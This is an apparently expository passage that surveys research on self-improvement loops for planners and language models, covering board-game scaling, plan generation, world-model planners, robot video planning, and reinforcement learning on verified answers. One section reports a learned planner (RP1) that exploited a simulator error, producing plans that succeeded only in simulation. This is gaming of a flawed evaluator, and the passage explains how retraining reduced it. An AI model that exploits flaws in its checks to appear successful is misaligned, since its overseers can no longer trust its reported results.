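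Jones also measured how much training can replace planning. Each tenfold increase in training computation allowed an agent to reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. For example, if an agent needed 150 playouts per move, one with ten times the training would need about ten. This ratio measures the effect of distillation. A developer who will use a system many times can do the extra training once and use less computation on every later run, including when the system serves as the planner for a successor.

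The returns to longer search shrank, as Braun's final chess program shows. It was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 playouts per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The last tenfold increase added 137 points, less than a third of the gain from 100 to 1,000 playouts.

Each of Jones's training runs followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of computation. An agent made little progress at first, then improved quickly, then leveled off. A single agent trained for longer would have stayed on its plateau. The steady gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in computation appears only when the best results from many runs are joined together, with larger networks, which Jones chose, replacing smaller ones as those level off.

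Larger networks do not always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero networks of increasing size on four games. Playing strength rose steadily with size in Connect Four and Pentago, but rose and then fell in checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Oware programs with different training settings became stronger still, so the fall did not come from reaching perfect play. Neumann and Gros found that in these two games many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks evaluated those positions more accurately, but the more important early ones less accurately. A system that generates its own training data can therefore use extra capacity to learn positions that matter less.

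### Plateaus and perfect play

Some plateaus come from practicing the wrong positions. AlphaZero starts every self-play game from the opening position, so a strong program spends most of its time on positions it already handles well. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead starts games from positions the program misjudged.

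They define the "regret" of a position at move t as

R = average of (V − z)² from move t to the end of the game

where V is the search's estimate for the move it chose and z is the final result. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a position that the program rated at +0.8 before losing contributes 3.24, while one it rated at −0.9 contributes 0.01. Another part of the network learns to rank positions by regret, including positions that the search considered but the game never reached. The program stores the worst ones and starts half of its new games from them. As it learns to judge a position correctly, the regret falls and other positions take its place.

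Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, the method finished an average of 77 Elo ahead of AlphaZero and 89 ahead of Go-Exploit, a 2023 method that restarts from earlier positions chosen at random. All three programs used the same number of playouts per move and trained on the same number of positions. Each round of the new method took about 25% longer with the small networks in these tests.

A test on a nearly finished program is more informative about plateaus. Tsai and colleagues took a 9×9 Go program that had trained for about 1,060 GPU-hours and won 69.3% of its games against KataGo, then continued its training for about 100 GPU-hours with each method. Its win rate was 70.2% after ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% after Go-Exploit, neither a meaningful change. The regret-guided version reached 78.2%, with only about 3% overhead per round. Ordinary training had stalled while the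 program could still improve substantially, and changing what it trained on restarted progress without a faster planner.

High regret identifies a mistake by the program only if the game's recorded result is correct. If a flawed judge supplied the results, the positions with the highest regret might be the ones the judge got wrong, and the program would train most on those errors.

Other plateaus come from the game. Jones's best Hex agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. At that point no planner can supply a better target, however fast it is, so the plateau doesn't show whether a loop with harder problems to solve would have kept improving. Jones's results across board sizes are more relevant to that question. Each step up in size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a loop that moved to the next board after mastering each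 one would need to become about seven times as efficient at every step to keep the same pace. None of the agents had to do this, because each trained on a single board size that Jones had chosen.

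## Experiments with learned planners and simulated worlds

A board game gives a self-improvement loop exact rules, a clear result and, in self-play, an opponent that improves along with the program. Puzzles and delivery problems have no opponent, but a computer can still check whether a plan works and count its steps. Robots are harder because their planners usually have to test plans in a learned simulator, which can be wrong.

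### A loop that learns to write shorter plans

*Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation* (Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes SiGPlan, a system that ran the whole self-improvement loop on four kinds of planning problem. It writes plans for rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages by truck and plane (Logistics), crossing a grid whose rows and columns slide (Labyrinth), and pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban).

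SiGPlan uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write out a plan one symbol at a time. For each kind of problem, the team first trained a model on 100,000 solutions from a conventional planner, which finds working plans quickly but often makes them longer than necessary. Each round of the loop then has these steps:

1. Draw 2,000 problems and have the current model write 200 candidate plans for each.
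2. Check every plan against the rules, and discard any that makes an illegal move or misses the goal.
3. Merge the remaining plans for each problem into a graph, in which each point is a state of the puzzle and each link is an action.
4. Find the shortest path through the graph from the start to the goal.
5. Use that path as the training target, unless an earlier round found a shorter one.
6. Fine-tune the model on the targets and start again.

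Merging can produce a plan better than any of the candidates. Suppose one plan reaches a certain arrangement of blocks after three moves and then needs nine more. Another reaches the same arrangement after eight moves and then needs four more. Both plans take 12 moves, but the graph contains a seven-move path.

After 15 rounds, the plans were shorter than the original model's by 39.3% in Blocksworld, 38.0% in Labyrinth, 11.5% in Sokoban, and 9.7% in Logistics. In these tests, the model wrote ten candidates per problem and submitted the shortest valid one. Gieselmann and colleagues also tracked the average number of actions per plan on a separate set of 1,000 problems.

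| Rounds completed | Blocksworld | Logistics | Labyrinth | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7 | 161.0 | 25.5 | 127.8 |
| 3 | 49.2 | 155.1 | 18.7 | 117.2 |
| 6 | 44.7 | 151.7 | 16.3 | 116.4 |
| 9 | 42.7 | 148.6 | 15.7 | 113.2 |
| 12 | 42.2 | 146.8 | 15.5 | 112.3 |
| 15 | 41.8 | 145.7 | 15.6 | 112.5 |

Every round used the same number of problems and candidates, but in Blocksworld nearly three-quarters of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In Logistics, performance improved more evenly and was still rising slightly at the end.

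The slowdown occurred even though the loop had improved the planner. Before the loop, merging 1,000 candidates per problem gave Blocksworld plans averaging 57.2 actions. Afterwards, the best of just ten candidates averaged 41.9. Planning of a given quality now took far less computation, which is one of the conditions for compounding. But the target plans were now only slightly better than the model's own. The original model's best-of-ten plans were 11.8 actions longer than those from the 1,000-candidate search, and after training the difference was only 1.0.

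On the Blocksworld problems where the shortest possible length is known, the trained model's plans averaged 30.2 actions with 1,000 candidates, close to the optimum of 30.1. In Labyrinth, the average leveled off further from optimal, at 14.4 actions even with merging, compared with an optimum of 12.8. The merged graph can only combine actions that the model has proposed, so it may never contain the best route. Gieselmann and colleagues suggest adding a search that explores beyond the model's proposals.

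They also measured how often the plans were optimal and how long they took to find.

| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Labyrinth | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal before the loop, 10 candidates | 12% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Optimal after the loop, 10 candidates | 79% | 56% | 65% | 87% |
| Optimal after the loop, 1,000 candidates | 96% | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| Average time, 10 candidates | 0.5 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
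| Average time, 1,000 candidates | 21 seconds | 113 seconds | 28 seconds | 408 seconds |
| Average time, conventional optimal planner | 3.7 hours | 4.6 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.7 hours |

The percentages cover only problems that the optimal planner could solve within 48 hours, so they describe the easier problems. In Logistics, these were 17% of the total. A conventional planner with a 20-minute limit found optimal plans for 106 of these 169 Logistics problems, slightly more than SiGPlan's 95, but the conventional planner's plans were longer on average across the full test set.

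The running times also leave out the time and compute needed for the loop. Its 15 rounds took between one and three and a half days, using 32 GPUs for training and 100 GPU workers to write candidate plans.

### Planning with a thousandth of the simulation

Like MuZero, many robot planners search inside a learned simulator, called a world model. These robot planners usually search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which is wasteful. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, simulates them all, keeps the best 30, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. After 30 rounds, it has simulated 9,000 sequences to make one decision.

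*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) replaced this search with RP1, a small network that learns to revise a plan. RP1 starts with a blank plan and simulates it. A value network estimates how far the result is from the goal, and the estimate's derivatives measure how a small change to each action would alter it. RP1 uses this information to output a revised plan. It revises the plan eight times, which takes nine rollouts including the first simulation.

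RP1 uses 1,000 times fewer rollouts than CEM, but it plans only 13 times faster when the chip serves one planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners share it. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in rollouts because a chip can run many simulations at once. CEM's 300 sequences are independent, so the chip can process them together, and CEM needs only 30 of these batches in a row. RP1 must run its nine rollouts one after another. RP1's advantage grows with 50 planners because each CEM batch then has 15,000 sequences, which leaves the chip much less spare capacity, while RP1 has only 50 rollouts to simulate at a time.

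Several teams have built fast planners for the same kinds of simulated task. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) also trains a network to revise plans. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes the revisions. Its system, HIJP, predicts an action from the current state and the goal, simulates the result, and continues from there.

| Planner | Simulated steps per plan | Speed-up over search, by the clock |
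|---|---|---|
| RP1 | 45, against 45,000 for CEM | 13 times alone, 67 times with 50 planners |
| LePlanner | 20, against 45,000 for CEM | 3 to 49 times, depending on the task and how often it replans |
| HIJP | 5 | 1.9 to 16.5 times |

These faster planners also succeeded more often than the methods they were compared with. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube to a nearby goal, RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time and CEM 80.0%, with both using the same simulator and value network. Across four tasks, HIJP succeeded in 86.8% of trials, compared with 81.9% for the best alternative.

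By Amdahl's law, a planner 13 times faster would shorten the earlier 100-hour cycle to about 26 hours, and one 67 times faster would shorten it only to about 21. Using the saved time for more planning would not necessarily produce better plans. Sommer and Schilling found that RP1's results improved with up to about eight revisions, and that further revisions made no noticeable difference.

A learned planner also adds work to each round. RP1 needs retraining whenever the simulator changes, which would happen every round in a loop that keeps improving its simulator. CEM can use a new simulator immediately. RP1's training requires no new experience from the environment, but choosing the best saved version took 43,200 test episodes for each combination of task and simulator.

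### Plans that work only in the simulator

Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures in the cube task and found that one of the simulators had learned to predict, wrongly, that the cube would attach itself to the arm when the gripper closed beside it. RP1 had learned to make plans that relied on this error, and those plans looked successful in the simulated results.

Longer searches are more likely to find such errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers an error that makes the plan look perfect. A planner that tries nine random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a planner that tries 9,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. Using few rollouts did not protect RP1, because it had trained inside the simulator and was rewarded for any revision that improved the predicted result.

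A simulator can also be accurate on its training data but inaccurate on the actions a planner considers. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compared prediction errors on recorded actions with errors on the planner's first candidates. For simulators that worked with ordinary robot actions, errors on the candidates were several times larger.

Sommer and Schilling corrected the simulator with new data. They ran the trained planner in the real environment (also a simulation, but one with reliable physics) and collected 3,600 episodes, including failures. They fine-tuned the learned simulator on a mix of these episodes and the original data, then retrained RP1 on the corrected version. This makes a closed loop, in which the planner's mistakes show where the simulator needs work.

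Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of retraining with each of two simulators. With the weaker one, RP1's score rose from 66.6 to 84.8 after the second round, which had done better than the first on validation tasks. The scale runs from 0 for doing nothing to 100 for perfect performance. With the stronger simulator, the score rose from 83.4 to 88.6 after one round, and the second brought no further gain. Two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would have continued. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

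Other methods keep the planner close to actions in the simulator's training data. LePlanner's training penalizes actions that are less typical than 95% of the recorded ones. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) used a network trained on a few hours of a robot's unstructured play to suggest actions for a tree search. They found that this made false predictions less of a problem. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) instead changes the simulator's training so that the predicted cost of a plan is closer to its real cost.

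Restricting the planner makes it more reliable but limits what it can discover. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses planning to help a robot recover when its usual policy goes wrong, reports that the candidate actions must be varied enough to include a correction, but that implausible ones cause simulator errors that the planner can exploit. Sampling near the policy's usual action reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In a self-improvement loop, the same restriction could also limit the quality of the training targets, since the best targets may be actions the system has rarely tried.

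### Training a policy on its planner's actions

*Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents BOOM, a method for controlling simulated robots. BOOM trains the policy, the planner's simulator and the value network together. It was designed to fix a mismatch in earlier systems, where the planner chose the actions during practice but the policy did not learn to copy them. The value network therefore learned about situations the planner reached, and tended to overrate the actions the policy preferred.

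In BOOM, the policy supplies some of the 512 short action sequences that the planner starts from. The planner simulates them, shifts its search toward the promising ones, and repeats this six to eight times before acting. The policy then learns to imitate the planner's past actions, with more weight on those that the value network scores highly. It also learns to maximize the estimated value of its own actions.

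The fairest comparison is with TD-MPC2, an earlier method that BOOM builds on. It uses the same kind of planner but does not train the policy to imitate it. On seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, where scores run up to about 1,000, BOOM averaged 878 and TD-MPC2 averaged 746. On seven harder humanoid tasks, BOOM averaged 821 and TD-MPC2 averaged 339. BMPC, which trains its policy only by imitation, scored 836 on the first set of tasks and 512 on the second.

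A later comparison, *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026), found less consistent gains. BOOM still did much better than TD-MPC2 on several humanoid tasks, such as walking over slopes. On ordinary walking, BOOM scored 928 and TD-MPC2 scored 891, a much smaller gap than the 935 and 644 that Zhan and colleagues had reported. On the hardest balancing task, both methods scored 102, far below the benchmark's target of 800.

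Boyalakuntla and colleagues raised the balancing score to 387 without changing the simulator or the search procedure. They trained the value network on more real rewards at a time, gave its estimates less weight when several copies of the network differed, and trained the policy more strongly to imitate actions from successful episodes. The score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 255, but the result supports Zhan and colleagues' view that the accuracy of the value network is the main bottleneck in such systems.

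BOOM searches before every action, which takes much longer than using the policy directly, and training on one task took about 50 hours. Zhan and colleagues list faster planning as future work. A planner like RP1 might shorten that time, but it would have to adapt to a simulator that changes throughout training.

### A robot that learns from its own attempts

*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes SILVR, a robotic system that plans by generating video and improves its planner in a loop. Given a camera image and an instruction, one network generates eight future frames that show the robot doing the task. A second network works out which actions would lead from each frame to the next. The robot carries out those actions, and after 30 attempts at a task, both networks train on the successful attempts.

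The main experiment used 12 simulated tasks that were absent from the original training data. Average success rose from 14.7% at the start to 51.1% after five rounds, but only to 53.1% after nine. Luo and colleagues suspect that progress slowed because the system settles on one way of doing each task and keeps collecting similar attempts. Progress also varied widely between tasks. Success at opening a faucet rose from 6.7% to 77.8%, but the robot never managed to reach over a wall and press a button, so the loop had no successful attempts to learn from.

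In a test of the self-improvement loop on a real robot arm, the arm had to push cups and open drawers in colors it had not trained on. Its success rate rose from round to round when the loop used a large video model trained on internet data. Without that model, the arm struggled to improve and sometimes got steadily worse.

Generating video is slow, so Luo and colleagues compared SILVR with a policy that outputs actions directly and retrains on its own successes in the same way. With the same number of attempts per round, the direct policy's success rate rose from 5.6% to about 23% in three rounds and then stopped improving, while SILVR reached 44.2% after four. Distilling SILVR's planner into a direct policy at that point gave 49.2%, more than twice what the direct policy had reached by training on its own successes. The comparison does not account for the extra attempts the direct policy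 could make in the same time, but its success rate had already leveled off, so more attempts of the same kind might not have helped.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here varies planning speed alone inside a closed loop and measures the rate of improvement over many rounds. SiGPlan and SILVR ran for enough rounds to show a trend, but each kept the same planning method throughout. The tests of RP1, LePlanner and HIJP compared planners of different speeds, but only after training. Sommer and Schilling's two rounds of retraining used only the fast planner, so they don't show how well a loop using CEM would have worked.

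The closest evidence still comes from board games, but Ota and colleagues kept the total amount of planning fixed, and Braun's searches that used less compute barely shortened the rounds.

A direct test would start two copies of a loop with the same networks, hardware and number of hours, and give one a planner that produces plans of the same quality ten times faster. Researchers would record how long each round took and how much it improved the system. If the faster copy improved three times as quickly throughout, the faster planner would have given a one-time gain that didn't compound. If its advantage grew from three times to four and then five, that would suggest compounding. The tasks would need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement over many rounds, since SiGPlan and SILVR made most of their gains in the first five or six.

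## Experiments with language models trained on their own checked answers

A language model's answer is often harder to check than a puzzle solver's plan, which can be followed to the end. But for many problems in mathematics and programming, the answer is already known or a computer can test a solution. On these problems, developers can run the self-improvement loop without tree search. The model attempts each problem many times, which serves as the planning step, and then trains on the attempts that a verifier accepts.

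Most of the experiments below check answers with what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls symbolic verifiers, such as answer keys and compilers, rather than with models trained to score answers.

### What more attempts buy

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

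| Chance of success per attempt | 16 attempts | 160 attempts | 1,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 56% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% |

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time, and nearly always in 160. A planner ten times faster would therefore supply a training target for almost every problem of this difficulty. It would add almost nothing on problems the model solves half the time, and little on those it solves once in 10,000 attempts. The value of the extra speed depends on how many problems fall between these two levels of difficulty.

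Training can have the same effect as faster planning. If a round of training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 20%, the model needs about a quarter as much planning to solve it, and at least one of four attempts succeeds 59% of the time. The loop can continue if training also helps on problems the model almost never solved, because the model then finds solutions to some of them in the next round.

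The formula also counts lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with five options, 16 blind guesses include the right answer 97% of the time.

### STaR and the problems a model cannot solve

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran an early version of this loop on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters:

1. Show the model a few questions with the reasoning written out.
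2. Have it write its own reasoning and answer for each training question.
3. Keep the attempts whose final answer matches the answer key.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those attempts.
5. Use the trained copy for the next round, and stop when the scores level off.

Because step 4 always goes back to the original model, only the training data carries the improvement from one round to the next.

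In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it solves no new ones. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads to that answer, a method they call rationalization. They then train the model on that reasoning as if it had written it without the hint.

In a test on adding two numbers, GPT-J at first answered less than 1% of two-digit sums correctly. One round of training with hints (rationalization) raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model answered 89.5% of one- to five-digit sums correctly. It also improved without hints, but it usually had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

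On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. STaR raised the score to 68.8%, or 72.5% with rationalization, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger. Gains were much smaller on grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds and only to 10.7% after ten more rounds with rationalization.

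Zelikman and colleagues increased the randomness of the model's answers to find more correct ones, but the trained models got worse because more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. Writing ten answers also took about ten times as long as writing one. A faster planner would have removed that delay but would not have improved the training targets.

### Search with a learned judge

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used tree search to choose better solutions. A policy network with seven billion parameters writes each solution one step at a time, in both words and Python code. The search discards steps whose code fails to run and scores the rest by how often they lead to the right final answer. Pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring steps are used to train a second network to judge steps. From the third round, this second network also guides the search.

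The loop ran for four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round, the policy trained on the two best correct solutions to each problem. The table gives the share of Olympiad-level training problems that the search solved, and test scores on MATH (a set of competition-style problems) and the 2024 AIME (a 30-problem competition for American high-school students).

| Round | Olympiad-level training problems solved | MATH, policy alone | AIME, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME, with search |
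|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 58.8% | 0% | | |
| 1 | 21.0% | 69.6% | 3.3% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 73.6% | 10.0% | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 75.8% | 16.7% | 87.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 78.4% | 26.7% | 89.4% | 50.0% |

The policy improved in every round, but the system with search made most of its gains in the second, which was the first to produce a reliable judge. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round policy but used the fourth-round judge, the MATH score rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Upgrading the policy as well added 2.4 points. In this loop, most of the improvement in planning came from evaluating steps better rather than proposing better ones.

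A much larger outside model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236 billion parameters), wrote the solutions used as training data in round one, although the paper's abstract describes the results as achieved "without distillation from superior models." OpenAI's GPT-4 had also written some of the problems. From round two, the small model produced its own solutions. By round three, its policy alone scored slightly higher than the large model, by 75.8% to 75.3% on MATH and by one problem on AIME. The experiment doesn't show how far the small model would have got if it had also generated the first solutions itself.

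Guan and colleagues also tested the value of better training targets by training the original model on two correct solutions per problem, chosen in different ways. The model scored 72.4% on MATH and 10.0% on AIME when the solutions were picked at random from the policy's correct ones, and 78.4% and 26.7% when they came from the guided search. Part of this difference may be because the search solved more of the hard problems.

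Faster planning would not have kept the loop going for long. In round four, the system made up to 128 more attempts at each problem it had failed to solve in 16, which helped raise the share of training problems solved to 90%. The researchers then examined 20 of the remaining problems and stopped the loop because the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and longer reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped both the tree search and the learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that received no examples of human reasoning after its initial training on text. It learned to reason by being rewarded only for answers that passed rule-based checks and for using the required format.

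For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If eight of the 16 answers are correct, A is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its A is about +3.9 and the others' is about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect.

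If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. As the table of attempts shows, a model that succeeds 5% of the time produces a mix of right and wrong answers in 56% of groups, and so does one that succeeds 95% of the time. Once a model has mastered its problems, it therefore needs harder ones to keep learning.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in all. It wrote a new batch of answers every 16 steps, for about 650 rounds. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the final score to 86.7%.

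The model also learned to write longer answers, using hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason, check its work and try other approaches. Its score and the length of its answers both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length. The model was getting better at planning, but each attempt also took more computation. The compounding argument depends on attempts taking less computation as the planner improves, so this result counts against it unless the better answers are worth the extra time.

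R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples. In one stage, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they combined the best answers from an intermediate model with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, in the team's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

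### Proofs that a computer can check

An answer key covers only problems that someone has already solved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that avoids this limit and applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A network with three billion parameters proposes proof steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A tree search tries these steps, and Lean checks them.

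A Go program can generate new positions by playing, but a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove. The AlphaProof team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about one million problems into about 80 million statements in Lean. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it. Before attempting these statements, the network had trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

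The main loop used about 80,000 TPU-days of computation, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. As training went on, AlphaProof needed much less search to reach a given success rate. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 playouts each, which earlier versions could not match even with vastly more search. Unlike R1-Zero, AlphaProof became a better planner while also needing less computation to run.

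For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can run a second loop. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on its attempts at those before returning to the original.

| Method and computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
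| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer solved about 11 percentage points more of the problems in each set. Training on variants for 50 TPU-days added another 10 points on the IMO problems and 6 on the problems from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. But the training used 100 times as much computation as the longer search, and the comparison doesn't show how well a search using that much computation would have done.

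At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of training on variants of each. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver-medal score. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

By October 2026, general-purpose models could do better without special training for Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) presents a simple program that lets a language model edit a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. When an attempt fails, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the program solved 670 of the 672 past Putnam problems in PutnamBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and proved eight statements that a database of research conjectures had listed as open. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions on a set of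 100 research-level problems for less than $0.30 per problem.

h1 plans but never updates the model's weights, so it lacks the training half of the loop. It does show how much a better model can reduce the cost of planning. Solving 66 of the same 100 research-level problems required a spending limit of $25 per problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than $9 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is rough, because the models come from different companies and prices don't directly measure computation.

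Moalla and colleagues also found that continuing one attempt can use fewer resources than starting several new ones. The formula for independent attempts does not apply to continued attempts, since each try builds on the last. But the longest successful attempts reached 95 hours of active work, so a loop that trained on such proofs could need about four days to get a single training target.

### How much time rollouts take

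Reasoning models plan in rollouts, which are slow to produce because the model writes each one token by token. In the simplest setup, training cannot start until the longest rollout has finished.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% or more than 90% of each training step. In the paper's own tests, rollouts took 49% of the step with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. By Amdahl's law, instant rollouts would make a step about twice as fast if rollouts took 49% of the time, 3.3 times as fast at 70%, and ten times as fast at 90%. As models learn to reason at greater length, planning takes up more of the cycle, so a faster planner becomes more valuable.

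Speculative decoding is one way to speed up rollouts. A process that needs little compute predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The standard checking rule leaves the probability of each possible answer unchanged. The method is harder to use in training than in an ordinary chatbot, because the main model changes with every update and the predictions can become outdated. *NgramRL* (2026) adds that training already fills the chips' memory, which leaves little room for a separate model to make the predictions.

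Developers can also use asynchronous training, which runs rollouts and training at the same time, as MuZero does. The model then trains on some answers from an older version of itself. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes a setup in which the answers are one update behind. Rollouts were still usually the slower stage, and speculative decoding made them 1.46 times faster.

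*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) used speculative decoding in training a scientific model, which made rollouts about twice as fast and the whole process 1.7 times as fast. Those figures imply that rollouts had taken about 82% of the training time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) compared its method with an already fast baseline and found smaller savings, up to 24.2% of rollout time and 15.6% of total time.

| System | What it changes | Gain in speed | Final ability |
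|---|---|---|---|
| *Intern-S2-Preview* | Speculative decoding | 1.7 times overall | Method does not alter the answers' probabilities |
| *EfficientRollout* | Speculative decoding | Up to 15.6% less time overall | Unchanged |
| AReaL | Asynchronous training | 2.77 times the throughput | Unchanged or better |
| LlamaRL | Asynchronous training | 10.7 times faster steps, on a very large model | Unchanged |
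| RollPacker | Groups answers of similar length | 2.0 to 2.6 times overall | Unchanged |
| APRIL | Finishes the longest answers in later steps | 22.5% more throughput | About 2% better |

The last four rows come from Gholipour and colleagues' survey. The tests used different models and hardware, so the speeds are not directly comparable. In most rows, developers got a similar model in less time. They could use the time saved to train for longer, but these results do not show how much that would improve the model.

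Larger gains in ability usually came from changing which answers the model trained on. ESPO, a method that stops attempts that look likely to fail, cut token use by more than 20% and gave a score of 46.3% on AIME. Stopping the same share of attempts at random saved as much work but gave a score of 42.4%, so the difference came from choosing the right attempts to stop.

DeepScaleR's developers first limited the small model's answers to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit in stages. They used about 3,800 chip-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training with long answers from the start. The model's AIME score rose from 28.8% before training to 43.1% after, but nobody ran the longer training, so the final score it would have produced is unknown.

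Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods, of which only 12 were reported to improve both the speed of the work and the amount learned from it. They also found that no two asynchronous methods had been tested with equally outdated answers, so it is hard to say how much speed developers can gain from such methods before the model learns less from each answer.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

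A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts before training and 90 times in 100 afterward has improved a great deal, but it is less clear that it has gained a new ability, since it could already solve the problem occasionally. If training only makes existing solutions more reliable, further rounds should stop improving the model once it produces those solutions consistently.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In 2025, Yue and colleagues used it to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training often improved the score on a single attempt, but that with many attempts the original model did as well or sometimes better.

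An example with two problems shows how both can be true.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it would be a worse planner for the next round of the loop because it can no longer find a solution to problem B.

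The likely cause is the same one that stopped STaR. When a group of answers contains no correct one, the model has nothing to learn from, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) also notes. This is most likely to happen on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

One possible reply is that the training runs were too short. R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times, making about 26 attempts at each. On a problem it could solve once in 1,000 attempts, it had a 2.5% chance of finding a solution to learn from. A run with 100 passes would make 1,600 attempts and have about an 80% chance. A faster planner would make such a run practical. But longer training could also reduce the variety of the model's answers, which would make rare solutions harder to find.

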